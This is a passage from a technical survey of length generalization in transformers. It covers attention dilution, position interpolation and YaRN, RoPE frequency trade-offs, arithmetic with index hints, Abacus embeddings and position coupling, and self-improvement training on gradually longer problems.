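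To keep the attention weight on one token steady as the text gets longer, a model has to widen the gap between that token's score and the others with the logarithm of the length. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) implies that a gap of $\ln\big((n-1)/0.1\big)$ is enough to keep 90% of the weight on one token. That is 9.2 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for 100,000. Lowering the softmax temperature, which divides all the scores, can widen the gap after training. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring token, but that token is more often the wrong one on larger inputs. Veličković and colleagues therefore adapt the temperature to the input.

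Spreading attention over more tokens also makes its output vary less from one text to another, because an average of many values varies less than an average of a few. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) measured how much one number in the attention output of Llama-3.2-1B's first layer varied across 100 sequences of each length. For random tokens without positional encoding, the standard deviation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the length, as it is for averages of independent values. It also fell clearly for ordinary sentences with positional encoding. Later layers thus receive less varied inputs on long texts than they did in training.

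Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, so applying it to the attention output might reduce the mismatch. Li, Boduljak and Zhou tested this in a one-layer transformer, not in Llama. It had to find the largest item in a set (argmax) or look up the value that belonged to a key. Order didn't matter in either task, which rules out positional encoding as a cause of failure. The models trained on up to 16 items, where they got over 99% right. Averaged over 100 runs, their accuracy on larger sets was:

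| Model | Argmax, 1,024 items | Argmax, 4,096 items | Lookup, 1,024 items | Lookup, 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.0% | 44.2% | 67.6% | 38.7% |
| Layer normalization | 81.0% | 49.2% | 71.7% | 44.1% |
| Adaptive temperature | 81.2% | 54.2% | 67.8% | 38.6% |
| Both | 84.0% | 58.9% | 71.7% | 44.5% |

Layer normalization gives consistent but small gains. It restores the overall scale of the output, but the individual numbers still vary less and less between inputs. Rescaling cannot recover the relevant value once the average has diluted it. Most transformers already use layer normalization elsewhere, so the benefit in a full language model might be even smaller.

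### Position interpolation and YaRN

In 2023, training a model on long texts from the start was expensive, and fine-tuning an existing model on them extended its window slowly. After more than 10,000 training steps on longer text, LLaMA's effective window had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Chen, Wong and colleagues instead scaled down the position numbers to fit the original range. Their method, position interpolation, extends a window from $L$ to $L'$ tokens by replacing position $m$ with $mL/L'$. If the window grows from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart.

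The model has never processed fractional positions, but they lie between positions it was trained on, and RoPE's curves are smooth. Chen and colleagues derive a bound on how far the attention score can deviate between two trained distances, and it is about 600 times smaller than the known bound for distances outside the trained range. Without further training, interpolation reduced LLaMA's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to below 20. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it was 6.95, slightly lower than the original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens. Longer texts give more context for each prediction, so this improvement suggests the model made some use of the additional text.

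Interpolation makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair now turns by a quarter of a radian from one token to the next instead of a full radian. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier models began to degrade when their windows grew by more than about eight times, even after fine-tuning. The fast pairs did not need interpolation, because they had already gone through every angle.

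YaRN therefore treats each pair according to the number of turns it makes within the original window. For the LLaMA models, it fully interpolates pairs that make less than one turn, leaves pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged, and blends the two treatments in between. In Llama 2, with its 4,096-token window, 18 of the 64 pairs are fully interpolated and 21 are unchanged. YaRN also counters the spread of attention by lowering the softmax temperature. It multiplies the scores by $(1+0.1\ln s)^2$ when extending the window by a factor $s$, or by about 1.63 for a window 16 times as long. Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to perplexity. They extended Llama 2 by a factor of 16 with 400 steps of fine-tuning, and by a factor of 32 with 200 more. The final model handled 128,000 tokens, although its fine-tuning texts were only 64,000 tokens long.

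### When stretching distances is the wrong repair

Interpolation stretches all the distances the model has learned. If it extends the window fourfold, a head that looked 100 tokens back will now look about 400 tokens back. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) argues that this stretching helps only if the relevant distances grow with the length of the text.

An experiment with a small two-layer model showed the difference. Each training sequence had eight labelled items followed by a query, and the query's label always matched that of the item just past the middle. The model could learn either to attend to the middle or to go back a fixed number of tokens, since both rules led to the same item. With sixteen items, the two rules lead to different items. Without interpolation, the model attended to the same fixed distance, and with interpolation it attended towards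 the middle. Interpolation therefore corrects the model if the task is to find the middle, but causes errors if the task is to retrieve from a fixed distance. The training data fit both tasks equally well, just as the data in the addition example fit both functions before the hidden jump after length 5.

Ordinary language seems closer to the favourable case. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie measured how much one token reveals about another at each distance, and the pattern stayed similar when they cut the same text into larger or smaller tokens. This is only indirect evidence, because they changed token size rather than document length. Arithmetic is different, because a longer list of problems doesn't put the digits within each problem further apart. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B long lists of unrelated problems with numbers of up to five digits. Without interpolation, the model did well inside its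 window and failed beyond it. With interpolation, it got some answers right beyond the window but did worse inside it.

Models also adapt their use of the fast and slow pairs to their training texts. In another experiment by Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, models relied on slower pairs when related tokens were further apart. The speeds of these pairs were close to $\pi/W$, which the theory predicts for dependencies up to $W$ tokens long. Models that learn their rotation speeds fit the training length more tightly. In *LeRoPE* (2026), such models got worse more sharply than ordinary RoPE models when they read past their training length unmodified, but extrapolated better than the others with YaRN applied.

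Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, identify a conflict that would remain even if every angle had appeared in training. The fast pairs let a head distinguish neighbouring tokens, but their contributions fluctuate almost like random noise over long distances. For a query about a country, the head might then score "France" above "chair" at some distances and below it at others. The slow pairs keep this ranking stable but barely change from one token to the next. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, no fixed difference in scores can avoid both problems beyond some context length.

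Wu, Du and Peng then estimated whether unstable preferences or blurred positions were the worse problem in each of 49 task settings, and strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads accordingly. Unstable preferences were usually the worse problem in reasoning tasks, while blurred positions were usually worse in tasks with several items to retrieve. Accuracy improved in about two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried several strengths on the same examples and reported the best. Still, one rescaling rule is unlikely to suit all tasks, because the two kinds need opposite adjustments.

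*Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids blurring short distances by keeping exact positions for the nearest 2,048 tokens and using coarser ones for everything further back. If the text is four times as long as the trained window, distant tokens share position numbers in groups of four, though each keeps its own key and value. The method changes nothing for texts that fit the window. It needs no further training, but it addresses only the unfamiliar angles, not the spread of attention.

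### Low perplexity and correct use of long text

Much of this research measured success by perplexity, which is a weak test of long-range reading because nearby words are usually enough to keep it low, as with ALiBi. In the arithmetic experiment, interpolation lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity even where most of its answers were wrong. At 16,000 tokens of context, its perplexity on the answer digits alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among the ten digits would have given.

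Tang and colleagues compared perplexity with task accuracy on Qwen3-8B, an open model with a window of 32,768 tokens. They measured accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding facts in a long text or tracking variables through it, and on HELMET-RAG, a set of questions about retrieved documents. The RULER and perplexity figures are averages over six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the four shortest of which fit within the original window. None of the methods they tested involved fine-tuning.

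| Method | RULER | HELMET-RAG | Perplexity on books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoPE | 73.1% | 47.2% | 12.80 |
| YaRN | 78.5% | 53.4% | 9.91 |
| Dynamic NTK (slows rotations as the text grows) | 83.5% | 55.6% | 9.13 |
| Dual Chunk Attention (reuses positions by chunk) | 81.1% | 56.1% | 8.77 |
| Self-Extend (groups distant positions) | 84.7% | 56.9% | 8.81 |
| Jet-Long | 86.7% | 57.3% | 8.73 |

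Perplexity and accuracy broadly agree, but not closely enough for one to replace the other. Dual Chunk Attention had a lower perplexity than Dynamic NTK and Self-Extend but did worse than both on RULER. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, YaRN cut perplexity from 14.84 to 12.08, but accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.1% on RULER and fell slightly on HELMET-RAG.

HoPE's stable perplexity should be read with the same caution. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* compares HoPE with DaRoPE, which rotates the slow pairs by a learned amount that depends on a token's content as well as its position. In billion-parameter models, both kept perplexity near 19 far beyond the trained window. The paper also reports results for two 50-billion-parameter models, one with each encoding, again trained with a window of 4,096 tokens. On short tasks, their averages were almost the same, at 54.3 for HoPE and 54.7 for DaRoPE.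 But on questions that required several documents, in a test with up to 32,000 tokens, HoPE scored 14.6 and DaRoPE 21.1. Removing the slow rotations prevents the collapse, but it may also remove information that helps a model connect distant passages.

### The same failure without attention

Mamba-2 is a recurrent language model that summarizes past tokens in a state of fixed size, so it has neither rotation angles nor a softmax over past tokens. Yet Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found that its perplexity can also diverge beyond its training length of 2,048 tokens. They attribute this to states that never arose in training. In one small Mamba-2 model, the standard deviation of the state's values at token 8,192 was almost twice that at token 2,048. An 85-million-parameter model began to fail on long text only late in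 training, apparently because it had overfitted to the states that short texts produce. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then started most training texts with the final state from a different text instead of the usual empty state. After 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, Mamba-2 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters kept their perplexity stable up to 32,000 tokens. Starting from random noise did not help the larger models, which suggests that they needed training on realistic states rather than just varied ones.

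## Adding numbers with more digits than in training

Transformers trained on short sums fail on longer ones mainly because they have to match digits with the same place value at distances that never occurred in training. These distances grow with the length of the numbers, but stay short in a long list of short problems. The most successful fixes mark which digits share a place value. With these marks, small networks trained on sums of at most 20 to 40 digits have added numbers of 100 or 200 digits.

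### One addition by hand

Take 653 + 49 = 702, and write 49 as 049 so that both numbers have three digits. A person works from right to left:

| Place | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 3 and 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 and 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 6 and 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry into it, the answer digit and the next carry are

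$$s_i=(a_i+b_i+c_i)\bmod 10,\qquad c_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{10}\right\rfloor.$$

Each column of an addition combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations are possible. Shintani (2026) points out in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* that the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100 already contain all of them. A longer sum therefore has more columns, in different positions, but no new kind of column.

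### How the network loses the columns

On paper, digits with the same place value are lined up in columns, but a transformer receives the sum as a single line of tokens. If all three numbers are written with the ones digit first, the example becomes 356+940=207. When the network is about to write the 2, the latest token is the equals sign, and the two ones digits it must add, 9 and 3, are three and seven tokens before that position. These distances are the same for every column, but they depend on the length of the numbers. For numbers with $n$ digits, they are $n$ and $2n+1$. Training on numbers of up to 20 digits therefore never requires a distance greater than 41, while adding 21-digit numbers requires 43.

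Absolute positions cause a related problem. In a 21-digit sum, the ones digit of the second number is at position 23. That position occurred in training, but it never held the second number's ones digit.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, models trained on sums of up to 10 digits often got 11-digit sums wrong by adding digits next to the correct ones. Placing matching digits side by side in the input did not help, because the models then put results in places next to the correct ones in the answer.

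A change of layout alone can cause failure. Shintani trained a very small one-layer network on all two-digit sums in the form 49+07=056, and it got 92.0% right. When the same sums had one more leading zero, as in 049+007=0056, it got 0.08% right. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44.3%, but networks trained this way still failed on almost all genuine three-digit sums. They used the hundreds place only to record a carry, which is all it does when two numbers below 100 are added. Larger networks may not fail in the same order.

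One way to keep the distances constant is to pad every number to a fixed width. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, training an encoder-only network on numbers of up to five digits. Accuracy dropped sharply at six digits when the network used absolute positions. With relative positions, it could add much longer numbers, though accuracy declined gradually and then fell abruptly at 50 digits. At that length the numbers filled the whole width, leaving none of the padding that had separated them in every training example.

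Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried to teach digit alignment through the training data. They added the same number of zeros to the right of both numbers, so that nonzero digits appeared in every place. A network with absolute positions got over 99.9% of these shifted sums right, but it failed on ordinary 10-digit sums, mostly in the ones digit, which receives no carry. Every training number longer than five digits ended in zero, and the network had apparently learned that pattern.

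### Reversed digits and index hints

If the model writes 702 in the usual order, it must start with the 7. Whether that digit is a 6 or a 7 depends on whether the tens carry, which depends on whether the ones carry. Changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the sum. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000. The model would have to work out all the carries before writing the first digit, using a fixed number of layers.

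Writing the answer in reverse, as 207, removes this problem. The model starts with the ones digit, and each later digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous column. The model can work out that carry from the previous column's two digits and the answer digit it has already written there. In the tens column, for example, 5 and 4 make 9, but the answer digit is 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go out. In general, a column passes on a carry if its two digits add up to at least 10, or if they add up to 9 and the answer digit is 0.

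Reversing the digits does not help the model match digits with the same place value. In *Extrapolation by Association*, models trained only on reversed sums of up to 16 digits still failed on longer ones.

Index hints address this by putting a letter before each digit to mark its place:

a3b5c6 + a9b4c0 = a2b0c7

After writing a letter in the answer, such as *b*, the model can look for the same letter in both input numbers and read the digits that follow, here 5 and 4. Because it matches by letter, the distance no longer matters. Training examples start at a random point in a long, ordered set of such symbols, so even short sums use the later symbols.

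*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* combined reversed digits and index hints with randomized positions and FIRE, the encoding that learns how attention should change with distance. Its best model, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, got over 98% of 100-digit sums right. With RoPE, NoPE or another relative encoding in place of FIRE, accuracy dropped visibly beyond 60 digits. Without index hints, no encoding generalized to sums longer than those in training, and NoPE and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums, the longest in training.

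Models trained on a wider range of lengths generalized much further. Those trained on up to 10 digits did not get beyond 10 digits, while those trained on up to 20 reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100.

### Abacus embeddings and position coupling

Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the letters as well as the digits. Two research groups independently moved the same information into the positional encoding.

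McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduce Abacus embeddings, which restart the position numbering at the beginning of each number. Numbers are written with the ones digit first, so 653+49=702 becomes 356+94=207. The digits of the first number get positions 1, 2 and 3, those of the second get 1 and 2, and those of the answer get 1, 2 and 3, so every ones digit has the same learned position vector. During training, the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so a network trained on 20-digit numbers also learns vectors for later positions. It has no learned vectors for positions beyond those used in training, which limits the length of the numbers it can add.

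Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, keep the two input numbers in their usual order, pad them with zeros and reverse only the answer. With a random starting value of 6, the example looks like this:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
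| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the model has just written the first 0 of the answer, at coupled position 7. To find the next digit, it has to add the digits at position 6 and check those at position 7 for a carry. In every column of every sum, the digits to add are one position below the latest token, and the carry comes from that token's own position. These offsets no longer depend on how long the numbers are.

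These are the main results:

| Method | Training digits | Test digits | Exact match | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE and randomized positions | up to 40 | 100 | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Abacus, standard transformer | up to 20 | up to 100 | 92.9% | mean of 3 |
| Abacus, looped transformer | up to 20 | up to 100 | 99.1% | mean of 3 |
| Position coupling, one layer | up to 30 | 200 | over 95% | median of 8 |

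The Abacus figures average over many pairs of lengths, so they include sums only slightly longer than those in training. McLeish and colleagues also report good results at 120 digits, six times the training length. Cho and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its loss on 200-digit sums, which gave them some information about the test lengths. They also tested index hints, using simpler encodings than FIRE and training on numbers of up to 30 digits. Those models did not generalize beyond 50 digits and failed completely at 70.

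Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer network with position coupling, two attention heads and $d$-dimensional vectors can add numbers of up to $2^{\lfloor(d-17)/2\rfloor}-2$ digits, which is about a million for $d=57$. A one-layer network without positional encoding cannot add numbers correctly. It averages over the same tokens in 12+34= and 21+34=, so it must begin both answers with the same digit, even though the correct first digits differ.

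A small trained network also learned something close to the hand-built solution. One head attended to the two digits of the current column. The other attended to the previous column's two digits and its answer digit, which together determine the carry.

### What differences between seeds imply

The 98% for index hints came from the best of ten runs that used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten networks reached a training loss close to zero and were perfect on the trained lengths, but on sums of 90 to 100 digits, some were nearly perfect and others got almost nothing right. Changing only the order of the data also made a large difference, although some initial weights did well with every order. Stronger weight decay helped slightly, and a model more than ten times as large was no more reliable.

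In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks from hundreds of random seeds on reversed addition with index hints. Training sums had up to 35 digits and test sums had 40. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The clusters remained when they measured loss instead of exact match, so strict scoring had not created them. One-layer networks never generalized, despite perfect accuracy on the trained lengths. Once networks were large enough for some runs to succeed, further increases in size gradually raised the share of successful runs.

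Solutions that fit short sums equally well have the same training loss even if they differ on longer sums, like the two functions that agree up to length $T$. The network's size and the input format affect how likely training is to find a solution that also works on longer sums. One successful run shows that training can find such a solution, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

Judging by their errors, the successful models with FIRE seem to have learned the right procedure, with occasional slips. In over 90% of the 100-digit sums they got wrong, only one digit was wrong, and columns with a carry were no more likely to be wrong than others. Models with the other encodings failed more systematically. They lost track of where the sum began or ended and often stopped too early.

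Marking place value in the encoding seems to make models more likely to add numbers longer than those in training. McLeish and colleagues found their runs fairly consistent, and the median result for position coupling was high. But three or eight runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

### Longer numbers and more of them

Position coupling keeps the columns aligned, but the model still has to attend to more digits at once when a sum has more numbers. To find the ones digit of 57 + 48 + 96, it has to attend to three digits, or to thirty if there are thirty numbers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) added a scratchpad that records the running total after each number, so that each step adds only two numbers. For the sum above, the model writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which are 0, 57, 105 and 201 with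 their digits reversed. The researchers also gave every token a second position number that shows which number it belongs to, so the model can find both the right column and the right number.

The training sums had 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. A two-layer network with two attention heads per layer reached a median accuracy of at least 90.0% on every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them means roughly one mistake in 10,000 tokens. The larger standard model, with six layers, had accuracy as low as 67.8%.

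The method needed both the scratchpad and position coupling. Without the scratchpad, position coupling failed on longer sums and on sums of more numbers. With the scratchpad but NoPE or FIRE instead of position coupling, the models failed completely at adding 13 numbers of 13 digits.

### Whether the repairs give away the answer

In these methods, a person who knows how addition works decides which digits share a label, so the network doesn't have to discover that numbers have columns. It still has to learn what the labels are for, how to add two digits, when to carry and where to stop. This is a limited task, since short sums contain all 200 column combinations many times over. Success at 200 digits therefore shows that a transformer can repeat a learned step far more often than it did in training, but not that it can work out the columns from short sums alone.

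A sorting experiment by McLeish and colleagues supports this reading, because labels for place value helped with longer numbers but not with longer lists. Their networks trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. Abacus embeddings, which supply these labels, scored 68.6% against 55.3% for FIRE when the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits, but 9.7% against 21.4% when the lists grew to as many as 30 numbers.

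A network can also learn the alignment from a related task. *Extrapolation by Association* trained models with ordinary RoPE on reversed sums of up to 16 digits, together with two easier tasks of up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where carries occur. In the successful runs, the models could then add numbers much longer than 16 digits. Training the models to copy the first of two long numbers did not have this effect, so long inputs alone were not enough. The method needs no special position labels, but it still needs long examples of tasks very close to addition.

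Multiplication is harder than addition because a digit in the middle of the product depends on many pairs of digits rather than one column. When one number stays short, specially designed encodings still work. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on 3-digit by 5-digit multiplication and generalized to 3-digit by 20-digit multiplication. When both numbers can grow, models with Abacus embeddings are nearly perfect within the training range of 15 digits but generalize poorly beyond it. Cho and colleagues' method did better, with a median accuracy of at least 78.55% on products of up to 20 by 15 digits after training on 10 by 10. It needed a two-stage scratchpad and three position numbers per token, all designed for multiplication.

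Ordinary text has no place values to label. Abacus embeddings apply only to digits, so a language model could use them alongside its usual position encoding. Adding them to RoPE or FIRE improved addition, but McLeish and colleagues did not test the combinations on natural language. Cho and colleagues restrict position coupling to tasks with a known structure and leave open how a model could find the right labels itself.

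*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers still struggle to add even binary numbers longer than those in training without index hints. *Rational Transductors* (2026) changes the architecture instead of using index hints, adding a component that can keep a running state, such as the current carry. After training on 10 to 40 digits, a small standard transformer got no 100-digit sums right, while the network with the added component had perfect accuracy up to 1,000 digits.

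Training on ordinary text may help with addition. *Extrapolation by Association* fine-tuned versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, saved at successive points in pretraining, on short reversed sums. Before fine-tuning, the model could hardly solve any. The longer it had trained on text and code, the better it did on sums longer than those used in fine-tuning.

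## Training on gradually longer problems

Researchers can change a network's training data instead of giving it place labels or a special encoding. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small standard transformer on short problems, then on its own answers to gradually longer ones. It progressed from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers without being given correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits.

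### The self-improvement loop

For addition with reversed digits, the loop works as follows:

1. Train the model for 10,000 steps on 2 million correctly solved sums of 1 to 16 digits.
2. Generate 50,000 sums that are one digit longer, and let the model answer them.
3. On harder tasks, discard answers that look unreliable.
4. Add the remaining answers to the training data as if they were correct, and train for another 1,500 steps. Half of the examples come from the newest batch and half from all the earlier data, including the original correct sums.
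5. Repeat with one more digit.

The model has 14 million parameters and no positional encoding. Getting from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds, or 126,000 training steps, more than twelve times the initial training. The main results were:

| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Length reached | Filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | none | near perfect |
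| Copying and reversing strings | 10 symbols | over 120 symbols | none | near perfect |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | length | over 98% |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | length and vote | near perfect |

Lee and colleagues also trained models to find the shortest path through a maze. The models started with paths of up to 9 moves and reached paths of 30 moves when three of them had to agree on every answer, but their performance collapsed without this filter.

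### Why small steps succeed where large ones fail

The loop works only if the model usually solves problems just beyond its training length correctly. In multiplication, going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 digits gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time, starting with 6 × 1 and 1 × 6. When the model had to multiply without writing intermediate steps, it generalized too poorly beyond its training lengths for the loop to work.

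Step size matters partly because attention spreads out on longer inputs. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied a one-layer transformer on LEGO, the task of following a chain of variable assignments. In the harder version, each assignment shuffles five items, and the model tracks where one of them ends up. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 move a given item to a given place. A model that attends partly to the wrong shuffle can therefore still give the right answer, so training on short chains does little to make its attention precise.

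Suppose 1% of the attention falls on irrelevant assignments at the training length. If the gap in scores stays the same, that share rises to about 2% at twice the length and about 50% at a hundred times the length. A model can tolerate 2% but probably not 50%. Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained on its own answers at length $2^k$ can solve chains of length $2^{k+1}$. Training at the new length then concentrates the attention on the relevant assignments again, which prepares the model for the next doubling. The proof covers a simplified network, but the usable length also grew from stage to stage in their experiments.

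Smaller steps also produce more correct answers to train on. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, fine-tuned language models for three rounds on their own answers, keeping only those that an automatic check confirmed. On school word problems, Qwen3-32B improved from 38.6% to 43.8%, but Llama-3.2-1B went from 3.0% to 2.7%. On easier mathematics problems, the small model improved from 18.9% to 36.1%, while the large one, which had started at 97.9%, got slightly worse. A better model has more answers accepted and so gets more training data for the next round, whereas a model that solves almost nothing gets very little.

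### How errors accumulate

Most of the labels a model generates for its own training have to be right, because errors carry over into later rounds. If each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, only 43% of the answers would be right after 84 rounds. Lee and colleagues call such a collapse an error avalanche. In reversed addition, models were usually less accurate on the next length than the labels they had just trained on.

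The kind of error matters as well as the number. When Lee and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the labels for 19-digit sums with random numbers of the same length, the model still performed well. Its own mistakes did more damage than random labels of the same overall accuracy, because it tended to drop digits near the end of the answer or write digits that were off by one, and it could learn these patterns from its own labels. The model's accuracy on sums that it had once labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds. Even so, models that had been through more rounds tolerated more injected errors.

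Neither filter needs the correct answers. The length filter discards answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, since wrong answers to problems of unfamiliar length are often too short. Without this filter, accuracy on ordinary addition deteriorated after a few rounds. The vote uses the variation between random seeds that makes length generalization unreliable. Lee and colleagues trained five multiplication models from different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. When multiplying 5-digit by 6-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. After seven rounds, accuracy on multiplying two 6-digit numbers was 13.7% without filtering and near perfect with both filters.

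Generating more data doesn't make up for a lack of filtering. A multiplication model that trained on five times as many unfiltered answers per round did even worse. In mazes, filtering by vote worked about as well as filtering with a program that checked whether each path was valid. But a vote can't remove a mistake that all the models share. If five models had all learned the function that adds 0.2 to the sum of six or more numbers, they would agree on every wrong answer, and self-training would reinforce the error.

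### A few long examples among many short ones

Adding a small number of long problems to the training data may be enough, if their correct answers are available. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained looped transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. The models were near perfect on these products but got every product with a six-digit first number wrong. The researchers then replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with examples that had a 35-digit first number, a method they call train set priming. Accuracy on 35 × 3 digits rose to nearly 100%. The 50 examples seem to be 50 long numbers rather than 50 fixed products, since the training procedure drew new three-digit multipliers each time.

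A model trained on short products and then fine-tuned on long ones needed 1,000 long examples, and it forgot how to multiply five-digit numbers. With priming, the model kept both abilities. Priming required at least 25 long examples, and the number needed grew slowly with training set size, from 30 for 1,000 examples to 70 for 10,000 and 100 for 100,000.

However, the primed models worked only at the lengths they had been given. A model primed with 35-digit numbers could multiply 35-digit numbers, but not numbers of 6 to 34 digits. A model primed only with even lengths failed on odd lengths. With 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35, accuracy was above 95% at every length. Priming can therefore teach additional lengths with very few examples, but it isn't length generalization, since the model has trained on every length it can handle. The failure on odd lengths also suggests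 that the model did not learn one multiplication procedure that works for any length.

### Training alongside a longer related task

The long examples can also come from a different task. *Extrapolation by Association* extended its addition experiment to subtraction, strings and mazes. Each model learned a main task on short inputs together with one or two related tasks on inputs twice as long:

| Main task | Trained up to | Related task | Trained up to |
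|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Reversed subtraction | 32 digits |
| Copy a string | 16 symbols | Find what follows a repeated fragment | 32 symbols |
| Reverse a string and swap upper and lower case | 16 symbols | Reverse only; swap case only | 32 symbols |
| Search a maze, backtracking from dead ends | 32 nodes | Find the shortest path | 64 nodes |

Models trained only on the main tasks did not generalize beyond their training lengths. When related tasks were added, the best of five runs often generalized to nearly the related task's length range, though results again varied widely between runs. The tasks had to share part of their procedure. Training on long string reversals did not help with copying, and removing either of the two related tasks in the third row weakened the effect, especially removing reversal.

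Transfer worked best when the related task's maximum length was between half and twice that of the main task. With a larger difference, the model may instead learn that one task has short inputs and the other has long ones. When transfer succeeded, both tasks also tended to depend on the same attention heads, which suggests that the model used one mechanism for both. But in the addition experiment, the related tasks extended the main task's range only to about their own limit of 32 digits, and accuracy stayed low beyond that.

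### Short-to-long order and random mixtures

An ordinary curriculum supplies correct answers at every length and presents shorter problems first. This alone doesn't make a model generalize to problems longer than those it trained on. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained all its models with a short-to-long curriculum. Ordinary transformers still failed at addition and copying when the input length exceeded the training maximum by ten, while looped ones remained almost perfect.

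A curriculum can still make a difficult task easier to learn. On parity, *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training in stages of increasing depth succeeded with 120 samples, whereas direct training on the full problem needed about 1.1 million. Direct training included no easy examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the order of examples matters. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard examples can also learn to apply a chain of functions. The model learns the easy examples in the mixture first, as it would with a curriculum.

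Liu and colleagues compared order and mixture more directly, in self-training with checked answers. One version of Qwen3-8B received easy, medium and hard mathematics problems in three separate rounds, while another received an equal mixture in every round. Both had the same number of questions. They also tried intermediate versions, such as one that was 80% staged and 20% mixed. The table gives the difference in final accuracy from the equal mixture, in percentage points, for five of the ten problem types they reported:

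| Problem type | 40% staged | 80% staged | Fully staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting several numbers | +7.7 | +17.1 | +10.6 |
| Multiplying and dividing several numbers | +4.8 | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Least common multiple | +0.3 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Place value | +0.3 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Nearest integer root | +2.5 | −4.4 | −6.6 |

The fully staged version beat the mixture on six of the ten problem types and lost on four. A partly staged version did best on nine of the ten. Liu and colleagues left out problem types on which the schedule made little difference, so the full set would probably show smaller effects. In a separate experiment on shortest paths, staging beat the mixture only once each round had about 2,000 to 3,000 questions. It helped most when the difficulty levels were moderately far apart.

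These comparisons tested models on the same range of difficulty as in training, so they measure how well the models learned rather than how far they extrapolated. The order of lengths also doesn't determine which rule a model learns. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models on documents of 10, then 25, 50 and 100 tokens. Only some models learned an algorithm that carried over from 25 to 50 tokens, and the curriculum didn't make them more or less likely to learn it.

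### Extrapolation or a longer training range

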